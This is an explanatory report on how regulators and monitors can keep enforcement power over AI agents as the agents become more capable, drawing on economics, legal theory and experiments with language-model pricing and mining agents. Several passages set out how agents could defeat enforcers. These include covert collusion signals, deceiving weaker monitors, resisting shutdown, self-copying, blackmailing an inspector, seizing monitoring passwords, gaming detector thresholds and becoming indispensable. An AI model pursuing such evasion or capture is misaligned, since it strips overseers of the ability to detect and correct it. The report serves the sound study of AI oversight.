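# Keeping enforcement power over AI agents ahead of their capability

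## What enforcement over AI agents consists of

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or other software with little human intervention. An early commercial example was OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which ordered groceries and booked restaurant tables by typing and clicking in a web browser. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) contrasts such systems with the language models underneath them, which only produce content when asked. In one of the article's cases, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The agent has to work out the steps itself, and some of the possible steps may break the platform's rules or the law.

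Rules restrain an AI agent only if they are enforced. An enforcer is any person, body or system that detects breaches of a rule, judges them or imposes the sanction. A sanction is a loss that follows a breach, such as a fine on the operator, narrower permissions, suspension or shutdown. Enforcement power is the ability to detect breaches and carry out sanctions, even against resistance. The question is whether enforcers can keep that power as agents grow more capable.

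### Why govern agents by incentives

Developers mostly try to make AI systems safe by shaping what the systems value. Usually, human raters score a model's replies, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of reply that scored well. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) doubt that this will work for capable agents. Training can leave a system with a goal that matches the intended one only in the training environment. In experiments with CoinRun, a simple video game, researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still got past the obstacles but ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Pierucci and colleagues also cite evidence that models can behave well during a test and differently elsewhere, and that agents that look harmless individually can end up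 colluding when they trade with each other.

Their alternative is incentive design, arranging rewards and sanctions so that the governed party is better off obeying a rule, whatever that party values. They explain the difference using Crawford and Ostrom's grammar of institutions, in which a norm specifies who must do what and when, and a rule adds an "or else", a formal penalty for disobedience. An instruction in an agent's prompt is a norm in this sense because it carries no such penalty.

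They also argue that a system of rules and sanctions takes less work to check than the agents themselves. Checking a population of agents from the inside means inspecting each agent and then each pair, since two well-behaved agents may behave badly together, and a hundred agents make 4,950 pairs. A system of rules and sanctions needs checking once, and after that the enforcer only has to keep track of each agent's standing. But that check must establish, among other things, that sanctions reliably follow breaches and exceed the gain from them. Neither stays true by itself as agents improve, so the work is saved only while the enforcer has enough power to maintain both.

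Legal theory offers an alternative to relying on sanctions. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) contrasts John Austin's account of law, in which a sovereign issues commands and is able and willing to punish disobedience, with an agent that takes an "internal point of view" towards law. Such an agent would comply even without the threat of sanctions, and might respect a law's purpose where a calculating agent would look for gaps in the wording. Sanctions would matter much less if developers could reliably build such agents and show outsiders that they had. Incentives are still needed where an agent's values came out wrong or outsiders can't check them.

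### Who can lose what

A sanction can fall on the operator (the person or firm that runs the agent), on the developer that built it, or on the agent itself. The usual sanctions for people and firms are fines, damages, loss of a licence and sometimes prosecution. These work only if someone can trace the act to a person or firm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives a fictional example, set in 2030, in which tracing fails. A householder lets an assistant improve the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with another company's service and a cluster of small, cheap agents. Three months later the FBI visits the householder because something in the chain had used a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that authorised one of the routes.

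Arbel and colleagues call the tie between an act and a responsible human "thin" identity. They think law will also need "thick" identity, a way of telling individual agents apart, so that the agent that misbehaved bears the loss. Agents will sometimes break rules without asking or telling any human, and an operator who cannot watch an agent closely has limited ability to prevent this, even under threat of a fine.

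Several proposals describe penalties for AI agents. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes counterparts to the penalties people face for collusion. An agent that learns from rewards receives a negative reward instead of a fine, and this can also apply to the recent steps that led to the collusion. An agent built on a language model faces limits on its access and deployment instead of debarment or prison, and a low score can keep it out of high-value transactions.

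Pierucci and colleagues arrange such losses by severity. An agent starts as active and moves with each violation to a warning, then a fine, then suspension. Good behaviour can return it to active status. They also consider a version with only two states, active and suspended, and concede that an aggressive agent may accept occasional suspensions and carry on as before. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) has the agent's trading partners impose the losses. Once someone has verified a breach, each partner narrows the offender's standing in proportion to the breach and restores it after remedy. The legal person behind the agent answers for the effect.

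Kolt doubts that traditional penalties would deter an agent, and quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey: "robots don't necessarily care about money". An agent does not by default value its funds or its freedom, so a fine or confinement may mean nothing to it. Designing agents to value them could backfire. An agent with its own money at stake has a conflict of interest with its user, and an agent that values its freedom has a reason to resist shutdown. Penalties also do not fix incompetence, which causes many of the harms from agents.

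Arbel and colleagues answer part of this. Even if an agent doesn't care about money for its own sake, taking away its resources sets back whatever goal it has, because it needs computing power to run. To give agents something to lose, they propose the "A-corp", a corporation owned by humans and run by AI systems that can hold property and litigate in its own name. This seems right for a long-running agent with plans and a budget, but it does little about a copy that someone starts for ten minutes' work and then deletes. In that case, the operator is probably the only sensible target for enforcement.

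### The compliance condition

Economists' standard model of when a penalty deters goes back to Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968 that treated lawbreaking as an economic problem. According to Fleury (2019), *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, the state in Becker's analysis sets both the level of punishment and the probability of apprehension and conviction. For AI agents it helps to split that probability, because catching an agent and making a penalty take effect are different tasks.

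Let p be the chance that an enforcer detects a breach, q the chance that the sanction then goes ahead, S the loss it causes and G the gain from the breach. An agent that breaks the rule gains G and loses p × q × S on average. An agent that responds to incentives, and is indifferent to risk, therefore obeys when

$$p \times q \times S \ge G$$

S must include everything the offender loses, including any part of the gain that the enforcer takes back. Both S and G are measured in whatever the agent is pursuing, which need not be money.

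Suppose that G is 100 and S is 300. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.8, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.8 × 300 = 120, which is more than G, so the agent obeys. If the agent gets better at hiding and p falls to 0.25, the expected loss falls to 60, which is less than G, so the agent disobeys. The table shows the same case with other values.

| Change from the first case | p | q | S | G | Expected loss | Does the agent obey? |
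|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.8 | 300 | 100 | 120 | Yes |
| Detection halves | 0.25 | 0.8 | 300 | 100 | 60 | No |
| Detection halves, but every sanction goes ahead | 0.25 | 1 | 300 | 100 | 75 | No |
| Detection halves, and the sanction rises to 500 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 500 | 100 | 100 | Yes, barely |
| p and q each fall by a tenth | 0.45 | 0.72 | 300 | 100 | 97.2 | No |
| The gain rises by half | 0.5 | 0.8 | 300 | 150 | 120 | No |

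Because p and q multiply, modest drops in both are enough to make the agent stop complying here. A heavier sanction can make up for poor detection, but only up to the amount the offender has left to lose, so a sanction of 500 takes at most 300 from an agent whose whole budget is 300.

Some current models fit the formula better than others. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company. A regulation called for purchases over $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified offer cost $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so a breach saved the company $2,400. When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was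 $2,400, which made the expected loss smaller than the saving. Compliance stayed at 100% in five models and fell in the other seven, most steeply in Gemini 3 Flash, from 100% to 34%, and in Gemma 4 31B, from 100% to 48%.

The formula does not predict this drop. The expected loss is zero with no penalty and still less than the saving with the small fine, so an agent that only compared the two would have broken the rule both times. If penalties deter, adding one should raise compliance or leave it unchanged. Okamoto and colleagues compare their result with a study of day-care centres, where a fine for collecting children late led to more late collections because parents treated it as a price. Announcing a weak sanction can therefore be worse than announcing none. Some models also disobeyed where the formula predicts compliance. Gemini 3 Flash complied only 18% of the time when the prompt described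 the rule as optional and the fine as large and likely. The fine in these tests fell on the company, so they show how an agent weighs a sanction on its operator, but not how it would weigh one on itself. The condition is best read as describing the agent an enforcer should plan for, which may not be the typical model of 2026.

### The legal game and the true game

The condition takes p and q as given. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007), a Nobel Prize lecture in economics, explains what a theory leaves out when it does this. Hurwicz worked on mechanism design, the part of economics that asks which rules would lead self-interested people to a desired outcome. A mechanism consists of the moves open to each player and a function that determines the outcome of each combination of moves. Economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of moves in which no player can gain by changing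 only their own, and some have concluded that such an equilibrium enforces itself.

Hurwicz denied it, because the argument counts only the moves that the rules permit, which make up the legal game. People actually play what he called the "true game", which includes every feasible move, legal or illegal, and the actual consequences of those moves. By his definition, enforcement succeeds when the outcomes of the true game make illegal strategies less attractive than legal ones. He thought it too strict to require that obeying the law be a player's best choice no matter what the others do, because a player who normally obeys may lose by doing so when everyone else cheats.

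The compliance condition covers plain breaches but leaves out another kind of illegal move, attacking or corrupting the enforcer. In the first case above, the agent gets 0 if it obeys and 100 − 120 = −20 if it breaches. If it can also spend 30 to disable the monitor and then break the rule, it comes out 70 ahead. Raising S from 300 to 3,000 changes nothing, because the agent never pays it. To deter the attack, it has to cost more than 100, or another enforcer has to notice and punish it. The agent could attack that enforcer too, which is the old problem of who guards the guardians. Hurwicz thought voters or honest officials could sometimes end this chain of enforcers.

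The formal argument for governing agents by sanctions assumes a working enforcer. Pierucci and colleagues subtract a sanction from the payoff of each forbidden action and prove that, if the sanction exceeds every gain from deviating, no agent profits by deviating alone. In this report's terms, they set p and q to 1. Their design relies on an "Oracle" that reads the logs for violations and a "Controller" that imposes penalties. The proof is sound for the game it describes, but that game includes no move that switches either of them off, and such moves matter most once agents are capable of making them. Pierucci and colleagues do propose stress-testing such systems for loopholes, and a companion paper reports a market experiment that tried the scheme on pricing agents.

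### What capability changes

More capable agents can lower p by hiding what they do. Pierucci and colleagues describe agents that coordinate through signals that look innocent to a monitor, placed in prices, timing or the wording of product descriptions. A high volume of activity also helps an offender. Kolt expects highly capable agents to be costly to monitor if they work at superhuman speed and scale, and some of their actions to be too unintuitive for anyone to anticipate.

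Greater capability can lower q even when detection is perfect. An agent may resist shutdown. It may also copy itself, so that suspending one instance leaves another running with the same goal. An agent that can rent servers for itself could move its work to a country whose courts ignore the order against it. Capability also raises G, since an agent that can run a whole business has more to gain from fraud than one that can only fill in forms. The effect on S is less clear. A capable agent with a large budget and long plans has more to lose, and the A-corp proposal depends on this, but S may not rise as fast as p and q fall.

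Capture means that an enforcer comes to serve those it governs, or another interested party, through payment, threat, persuasion, dependence or seizure of its systems. It differs from evasion, which leaves the enforcer honest. The interested party may well be a human, such as an operator who profits from the breach. Hurwicz describes ordinary bribery, in which members of an agency took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage on to their own supervisors. An AI agent could use a threat if it found something compromising in an inspector's mail and offered to keep quiet in return for a clean report. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown, so the example is not far-fetched.

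In capture by persuasion, an agent repeatedly convinces a human reviewer that forbidden transfers had approval. In capture by dependence, a regulator keeps its case files on a developer's system and cannot suspend the system without stopping its own work. In capture by seizure, an agent obtains the administrator's password for the monitoring software and then controls what the software records.

Three strategies are meant to keep enforcement ahead of agents' capability. One caps the resources that agents command, such as computing power, money, permissions, running time or copies of themselves. Another gives enforcers AI systems of their own. A third spreads enforcement over many parties, so that an agent would have to defeat or corrupt several of them. The objection to all three is that someone can capture the new enforcer each one creates, whether that is the body that sets the cap, the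 AI system that monitors agents or the group that punishes them.

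## What it means for enforcement to be ahead of capability

All three strategies aim to keep enforcement ahead of the agents. But an enforcer can be ahead in intelligence, money, legal authority or control of the machines, and a lead in one of these doesn't guarantee a lead in the others. The compliance condition suggests judging the lead by the agent's incentives. Enforcement is ahead of an agent on a given rule when the agent loses, on average, at least as much as it gains by breaking the rule, and has no net gain from attacking the enforcer. So an enforcer may be ahead of an agent on one rule and behind it on another.

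### Ahead of whom, and at what

Intelligence here means the ability to work out what is true and which actions would achieve a goal. Power means the ability to bring about a result against resistance. A traffic warden can fine a physicist for parking illegally, even if the physicist is more intelligent. Intelligence often helps in gaining power, but doing so takes time and access. An agent that knows how to disable a monitor can't do so if it has no connection to it. Conversely, a regulator may have the legal right to switch off any data centre in the country but not know which one is running the agent.

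Whether enforcement is ahead also depends on how many agents break the rules at once. Suppose an enforcer has 100 units of effort, such as analysts' hours or computing power, and each agent can put 1 unit into evasion. The enforcer has a 100 to 1 advantage over a single agent. If 25 agents break the rule at once, it can put 4 units into each case, and if 400 do, only a quarter of a unit. While most agents obey, the enforcer can concentrate on the few that don't, which gives the rest a reason to keep obeying. Once most agents cheat, each is fairly safe from enforcement. The same enforcer can therefore be ahead in one population and behind in another, even if the agents are identical. Its position is worse if agents pool their resources.

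An enforcer that is stronger overall can still be weaker where a breach happens. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) is about Colonel Blotto games, which game theorists use to study this problem. In these games, two sides divide their forces among several battlefields. If an enforcer spreads 20 units evenly over ten systems, each system gets 2. An agent with 5 units can put them all into one system and outnumber the guard there by 5 to 2, even though the enforcer has four times as many units in total. Similarly, a monitor that is far better than the agent at law and accounting will still lose if the breach depends on finding software flaws and the agent is better at that.

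### The contest success function

Economists who study wars, lawsuits and lobbying often use a contest success function, a formula that turns the effort on each side into a probability of winning. In the commonest version, the enforcer prevails with probability

$$P = \frac{E^m}{E^m + A^m}$$

where E is what the enforcer brings to the contest, A is what the agent brings, and m is how decisive an advantage is. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, call this the ratio form, because only the ratio of E to A matters. Gordon Tullock used it in 1980 to study rent-seeking, the effort people spend on winning privileges. The economist Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, applied the same kind of function to litigation and crime. For AI agents, the prize could be whether the enforcer detects a breach, or whether a sanction goes ahead once it has.

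If the enforcer brings four times as much as the agent and m is 2, then P is 16 / (16 + 1), or about 0.94. The table gives the other cases.

| E/A | P when m = 1 | P when m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 16/17 ≈ 0.94 |
| 1/4 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/17 ≈ 0.06 |

A higher m helps whichever side is ahead. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls a contest "rich-rewarding" when this exponent is above 1 and "poor-rewarding" when it is below 1. As m approaches zero, the result becomes a coin toss regardless of effort, and as m grows without limit, the stronger side always wins. An enforcer should therefore prefer decisive contests if its lead is secure and noisy ones if it expects to fall behind. Random audits add this kind of noise because skill doesn't help an agent predict a date chosen at random.

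The formula also shows that the lead an enforcer needs depends on the stakes. Take the earlier case, where the sanction S is 300 and the gain G is 100, and suppose detection is certain, so the only contest is over carrying out the sanction. The agent obeys if P × 300 is at least 100, so P must be at least 1/3. With m = 1, the enforcer then needs only half of what the agent has. If the gain rises to 270, P must reach 0.9, and the enforcer needs nine times as much as the agent. If detection is also a contest on the same terms, the enforcer has to win twice. With the gain back at 100, P² must then be at least 1/3, so P must be about 0.58 and E about 1.37 times A. An enforcer can therefore be weaker than the agent and still be ahead, in that the agent obeys, if the sanction is heavy enough compared with the gain.

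These averages are good enough only if the enforcer can recover from a defeat. A regulator that fails to collect one fine in five can raise the fine, but one that loses control of its own monitoring system may never get another chance to enforce anything. If each attempt to seize the system is independent and the enforcer wins with probability 0.8, its chance of surviving ten attempts is about 0.11. At 0.94, the chance is still only about 0.55. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* assumes that the winner takes the resources of both sides and the loser keeps nothing, which fits seizure better than fines. To guard against seizure, an enforcer needs to be ahead even where it is weakest, because a capable agent will look for those weaknesses.

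In the formula, E and A are the resources each side commits, which may be quite different from what it owns. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) argues that poorer contenders have reason to commit a larger share of their resources to a conflict, so they often gain on richer ones unless the conflict is very decisive. An agent facing deletion could commit everything it has to avoiding it, while a regulator has other duties and an annual budget.

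The basic version also treats a unit of effort as equally useful on both sides. Jia and colleagues give a variant in which one side turns effort into success more effectively, by a factor a:

$$P = \frac{aE^m}{aE^m + A^m}$$

A good position can make up for having fewer resources, but less so in more decisive contests, where m is higher. Suppose the enforcer has only a quarter of the agent's resources but has an edge of a = 16, perhaps because it designed the building and holds the keys. With m = 1, this edge restores P to 0.80. With m = 2, it restores P only to 0.50, because the agent's fourfold advantage in resources now counts as sixteenfold.

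Another variant adds a constant to the denominator to allow for a draw. If E is 4, A is 1, m is 1 and the constant is 1, the enforcer's chance of winning falls from 0.80 to 0.67. In enforcement, a draw usually benefits the offender, because the offender keeps its gain when an investigation ends without a result.

It's also an open question whether the odds in a contest between an agent and its monitor depend on the ratio of their efforts. Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which the odds depend on the difference. The economist Ewerhart explains its appeal by pointing to accounts of military practice, which suggest that extra troops bring increasing returns while a side is outnumbered and declining returns afterwards. The ratio form lacks this pattern. The choice matters in the long run, because the ratio form leaves the odds unchanged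 when both sides double their effort, while the difference form shifts them further towards whoever was already ahead. With m = 1, the difference form gives the stronger side a 0.95 chance of winning a contest of 4 against 1, and a 0.998 chance in a contest of 8 against 2. On the difference form, an enforcer that started behind would see its odds worsen even if it matched the agents' growth rate.

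### Does the enforcer have to be cleverer?

The case for yes starts with detection. An enforcer has to recognise a breach, and a cleverer agent can choose one that the enforcer wouldn't recognise, or argue its way out of blame afterwards. Pierucci and colleagues warn that more capable agents can learn to deceive less powerful models that monitor them. Human enforcers face a similar problem, since training on human ratings can make a model's wrong answers more persuasive, according to research cited in the group's companion paper. Whoever writes the rules also has to find the loopholes before the agent does, which looks like a contest of intelligence in which the agent acts after the rules are written.

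Enforcement arguably doesn't require understanding an agent's reasoning, because it acts on conduct, which may be simple to check even when the reasoning is not. A weighbridge detects an overloaded lorry regardless of the driver's intentions. Pierucci and colleagues build on this idea by proposing an institution that uses only public evidence, such as logs of actions and messages, and works the same way whether the agent is a simple program or a language model.

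Both sides are partly right, and I think the disagreement comes down to whether a breach leaves evidence that a simple check can detect. Three cases help show which breaches do.

A jailer can hold a far more intelligent prisoner for decades, because the walls don't depend on the jailer's intelligence. He also doesn't need to foresee every escape plan if they all require getting through the same locked door. The prisoner's best hope is usually to manipulate the jailer, by finding out what he wants or fears, or to get help from outside. Most of the jailer's lead therefore comes from limiting the channels through which the prisoner can influence anyone or anything. This is harder with AI agents, because people deploy them to do things, and that requires giving them such channels. A prisoner who keeps the prison's accounts, answers the governor's letters and orders the locks is useful, but those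 jobs leave him barely confined.

A mathematician can check a proof that she could never have found. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Similarly, she can check a long proof by a far cleverer author if each step follows from earlier ones by a rule she knows. But the author has shown her every step, whereas an enforcer has to search for a breach that someone is hiding. A proof also establishes only the statement it was written to prove. "The accounts balance" can be checked this way, but "no customer was misled" probably can't, because nobody has reduced it to steps.

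In the last case, a regulator doesn't understand a chemical firm's process but owns the only plant that makes a catalyst the firm needs. If the regulator stops deliveries, production stops, however clever the firm's chemists are. But the regulator still has to know when to stop deliveries, and an ingenious firm can keep breaking a rule about waste if nobody finds the waste.

### Chokepoints and cheap checks

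A chokepoint is a resource or route that an agent needs and the enforcer controls. The catalyst and the prison door are both chokepoints, and for an AI agent one might be a cloud account or a payment system. In the compliance condition, control of a chokepoint raises q, the chance that a sanction goes ahead, and easy verification raises p, the chance of detection. Neither can replace the other. In the earlier example, when detection fell to 0.25, the agent lost only 75 on average, against a gain of 100, even with a sanction that always went ahead.

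The two work best together. The regulator can supply the catalyst only to firms that first show where their waste goes, so the firm has to produce the evidence and the regulator only has to check it. If the regulator can't follow the explanation, the firm gets nothing, so firms no longer gain by confusing the regulator. But honest firms with complicated explanations also get nothing, and a firm can gain a great deal from a persuasive false explanation.

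Control of a chokepoint can make up for an enforcer's lesser capability if the agent can't find a substitute in time, the agent can't access the controls, and the enforcer can accept the consequences of using it. A capable agent will try to undermine each of these conditions. It can stockpile the resource before it breaks the rule, learn to get by on less, or buy more through intermediaries under other names. It can choose a breach that achieves its aim in an hour when cutting the supply takes a month to have any effect. It can also make itself indispensable. If an agent runs a hospital's admissions, an official who cuts off its servers also closes the hospital, and may well decide not to. Chokepoints are therefore less effective against agents that people have come to rely on.

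### Sanctions in a market of language models

The framework of Pierucci and colleagues tries to put enforcement on the side of this line where verification is easy. It centers on a governance graph, a public map of an agent's possible standings, from active to suspended. Each standing determines which actions the agent can take. A machine-readable file called the manifest lists the rules, triggers and penalties. The framework also limits the enforcing program, which can make only the moves in the manifest and records each one in a log that it can add to but not alter. Outsiders can compare the manifest's cryptographic fingerprint across runs to confirm that the rules haven't changed.

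Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in the companion paper on pricing agents. They used a Cournot market, a standard model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms sold the same two products. A separate language model ran each firm, with instructions to maximise long-run profit, and could produce up to 100 units a round. Each model received the prices, quantities, profits and market shares from the last thirty rounds and kept notes from round to round. The firms could not communicate with each other.

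In this kind of market, two firms can do well if each takes one product and leaves the other alone. Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that language models drift into this division without being told to collude. The models often settled on a split of about 80 units to 5.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. In the ungoverned one, the firms just pursued profit. In the "constitutional" one, each prompt also contained a fixed notice that prohibited collusion, market division and holding back output, and warned that someone might be monitoring. In the "institutional" one, a program monitored the market and imposed sanctions. The researchers tested six pairings under each regime. Three matched a model with itself (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash) and three matched different models. Each pairing had five runs in each of three batches, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

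The detector was an ordinary program with fixed thresholds, and it used no language model. It looked for four signals:

- both firms changing their quantities sharply in the same direction in one round
- the difference between the firms' quantities staying small for several rounds
- one firm dominating a product
- a firm concentrating its output on one product

The researchers set the thresholds to avoid false alarms, at the price of missing some collusion in early rounds.

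As in the framework, the sanctions escalated from a warning to fines to suspension. A warning cost nothing. Fines were 35%, 75% and then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and a suspended firm produced nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds. After two consecutive rounds of improvement, a firm earned a credit that it could spend to lower its fine by one level. Each round, both firms received a notice of their standing and how to restore it.

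Whether the fines should deter collusion depends partly on their size. A 35% fine leaves a firm 65% of its profit, so collusion still pays if it earns more than about 1.54 times the competitive profit, leaving aside the $200 minimum. With a 75% fine the multiple is 4, and with a 100% fine a detected firm gains nothing from that round. Firms could treat the lower fines as a price for colluding.

The researchers scored each run by comparing it with the market's Nash equilibrium, the benchmark for firms that compete without coordinating. They measured how much one firm dominated each product and how much each firm specialised, then sorted runs into tiers from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe). A run was severe if, for example, concentration was more than 80% above the equilibrium level.

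| Regime | Mean tier | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion | Mean total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungoverned | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% | 79,829 |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% | 76,711 |
| Sanctions | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% | 66,815 |

Severe collusion occurred in 45 of 90 runs with no governance, 40 with the written prohibition and 5 with sanctions. Sanctions lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. The prohibition lowered it for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60.

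The sanctions did not make the firms behave well from the start. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, with at least one of these in 81 of the 90 runs. It also blocked 244 requests for suspension because the firms hadn't coordinated for long enough to qualify. No run reached tier 0, so some excess remained in every run.

The difference is large, and the researchers fixed the sanction rules before collecting these runs, but it's harder to tell what caused the difference. The notices under the sanction regime advised firms to "diversify across commodities", which is close to an instruction for passing the test. The written prohibition also named market division, but gave no feedback from round to round. None of the three regimes sent the same notices without fines, which would have separated the effect of the advice from that of the fines. The detector also tracked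 concentration and specialisation, the same measures that decided the score. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to satisfy fixed thresholds without giving up the behaviour the thresholds are meant to catch.

The larger limit is that the enforcer's lead in the experiment was complete and permanent. The detector received the exact quantities each firm chose, and no firm could alter it. The market program deducted fines automatically, so a firm could not refuse payment, hide its profit or move elsewhere. In Hurwicz's terms, the true game was the same as the legal game. The experiment is good evidence that, given such a lead, sanctions change the behaviour of language models where a written rule mostly fails. It did not test whether an enforcer could keep that lead against agents able to attack it.

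### Changing the agents and keeping the institution

If enforcement depends more on the institution than on the agents' character, it should still work when the agents change. The Cournot results offer some support, since one set of rules worked for three models and their pairings. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) went further in *Where Reliability Lives* by replacing simple programmed agents with a language model while keeping the institution the same.

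Their setting was a simulated mining settlement whose inhabitants drew water, dug ore and hauled it. A ledger checked every attempted act against the actual state of the simulated world, then either added it to a single permanent history or refused it and returned a reason. This prevents invalid acts, whereas the sanctions in the Cournot market penalize violations. Because a refused act has no effect, the agent gains nothing that a penalty would need to outweigh.

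The researchers named five properties in advance: one accepted history, a reason for each refusal, duties that anyone could recover from the record, no piece of work accepted twice, and no false claim of completion accepted. All five held when DeepSeek's V4 Flash model replaced the original agents in twelve runs, although behaviour changed greatly. In quiet weeks, the language model completed 321 to 429 accepted acts per run, compared with 16 to 18 for the original agents. When another agent held a resource they wanted, the original agents tried again about 41 times per run, while the language model gave up after one to three attempts.

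The experiments tested some of these properties harder than others. The language model made 2,581 claims to have finished a duty, and all were true, so the ledger never had to reject a false one. In another experiment in the series, which tested refusals harder, the researchers told the original agents about a batch of ore that didn't exist. Agents set to trust the source made 5,455 attempts to act on it over six runs, and the ledger refused every one. Agents set to distrust the source made none. The ledger protected the record in both cases, but only the agents' distrust prevented wasted effort.

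An enforcer can have complete control over what counts as done and still not know who did it. In a separate set of runs, saboteurs cut the supports of mine faces at night and a tribunal had to explain the collapses. The tribunal examined a face closely only if its condition had changed suddenly, and an early version kept no record of the previous reading. That version blamed an innocent party in 44 of 107 cases of sabotage. Once the readings included their history, the tribunal blamed an innocent party in 4 cases. When the researchers made the tool marks unreadable, a tribunal that relied on the inhabitants' beliefs blamed innocents in 60 of 102 cases, and one that ignored those beliefs left all 102 unexplained.

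Wrongful sanctions weaken deterrence as well as being unfair, because they lower the reward for obeying. If r is the chance that an obedient agent suffers the sanction anyway, the compliance condition becomes

$$(p \times q - r) \times S \ge G$$

In the original example, p × q was 0.4 and the expected loss was 120. If r is 0.1, the agent's expected loss is only 90 higher if it breaks the rule than if it obeys, so an agent that stands to gain 100 will break it. A powerful enforcer can therefore fall behind because its evidence is poor, even if it keeps all its power to punish.

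Marsden and colleagues ran only three trajectories in each condition of the replacement experiment and tested only one language model. They also point out that none of their interventions gave a capable agent a reason to look for a way around the institution. The researchers scripted their saboteurs to work at night, so the saboteurs never had to discover that nobody was watching then.

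## The pacing problem: why regulators adopt technology later than those they regulate

In the Cournot market and the mining settlement, the enforcer's lead was fixed when the experiment began. Outside such experiments, developers release more capable agents every few months, so enforcers have to improve as well. The pacing problem is that law and regulators tend to adapt to a technology more slowly than those they regulate. The standard account is *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Marchant argued that the gap exists because legislators often write laws as if technology stood still, and because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adjust.

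David Collingridge described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have formed around it, and changing it is hard. So acting early isn't always better. A regulator that equips itself in the first year may buy tools for breaches that never become common. But if it waits for evidence, hospitals and banks may no longer be able to run without the agents it wants to restrain.

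### Late rules, late understanding and late equipment

Regulators can be late to make rules, to understand the technology, or to acquire technology of their own. These lags have different causes, and fixing one may not fix the others.

Rules come late because drafting them, consulting on them and passing them takes time. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, a speech as chief executive of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Rathi (2026) said, "Legislation will never keep up." One of his examples was Buy Now Pay Later, a form of short-term consumer credit, which took about six years to come under the FCA's authority.

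A regulator may also have a rule that covers agents but not know how to apply it. The European Union's AI Act doesn't define "agent". In *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), Nannini, Smith and colleagues regard this as deliberate, since the Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include agents without an amendment for each new design. But by early 2026 the AI Office, the European Commission's body for overseeing general-purpose models, had published no guidance specifically on agents. Security researchers had catalogued ways of attacking agents, but too late to be included in the working drafts of the EU's cybersecurity standard.

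A regulator's understanding of an agent also goes out of date. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most reporting under the Act takes place before a product reaches the market. A report can be accurate when it is filed and still miss what the agent does a year later with new tools. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) describe how this happens in finance in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*. A firm starts an agent as a cautious pilot, then gradually relaxes the requirements for human confirmation until the agent has far more authority than the pilot's controls allowed for.

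A regulator that has the rule and understands the technology may still lack data, computing power, software and people who can use them. Firms are well ahead. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports a Bank of England and FCA survey, published in October 2026, in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support human decisions. Those firms may not be typical of the sector, but the FCA was still developing its own agents when the survey was published.

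New agencies take even longer. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority was proposed in 2021, after a major scandal, and expects to be fully operational in 2028. Cyprus Mail's *Europe’s anti-money laundering body set to be fully operational in 2028* (2026) reports that the authority had met its initial target of hiring 120 of a planned 432 staff.

### Why equipment comes last

Pay is the cause with the clearest numbers. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the AI Office offers senior technical staff a base salary of $52,000 to $109,000. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, offers $126,000 to $175,000, and the European offices of leading AI companies offer $241,000 to $422,000. Slow recruitment and the need to balance staff across member states also make the AI Office's posts harder to fill. But the British salaries show that a government body can pay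 more, so part of the gap is a choice. There is also some evidence that public bodies can attract candidates. Hundreds of people applied for two senior AI posts at the FCA, according to EconoTimes' *FCA Official Says Hundreds Applied for Senior AI Roles as Oversight Grows* (2026), though that figure doesn't show how many were qualified or how long those hired will stay.

Procurement slows regulators down. A firm can often open an account for a new model and start using it the same day. A public body usually has to write a specification, invite bids and give losing bidders time to object, and by then the product it specified may be obsolete. Regulators also need a great deal of computing power to test advanced models, and Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear guidance in the AI Act on how the AI Office should get it. Renting it from a commercial cloud could be unsafe when the tests involve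 sensitive data. The UK institute instead has priority access to national supercomputers.

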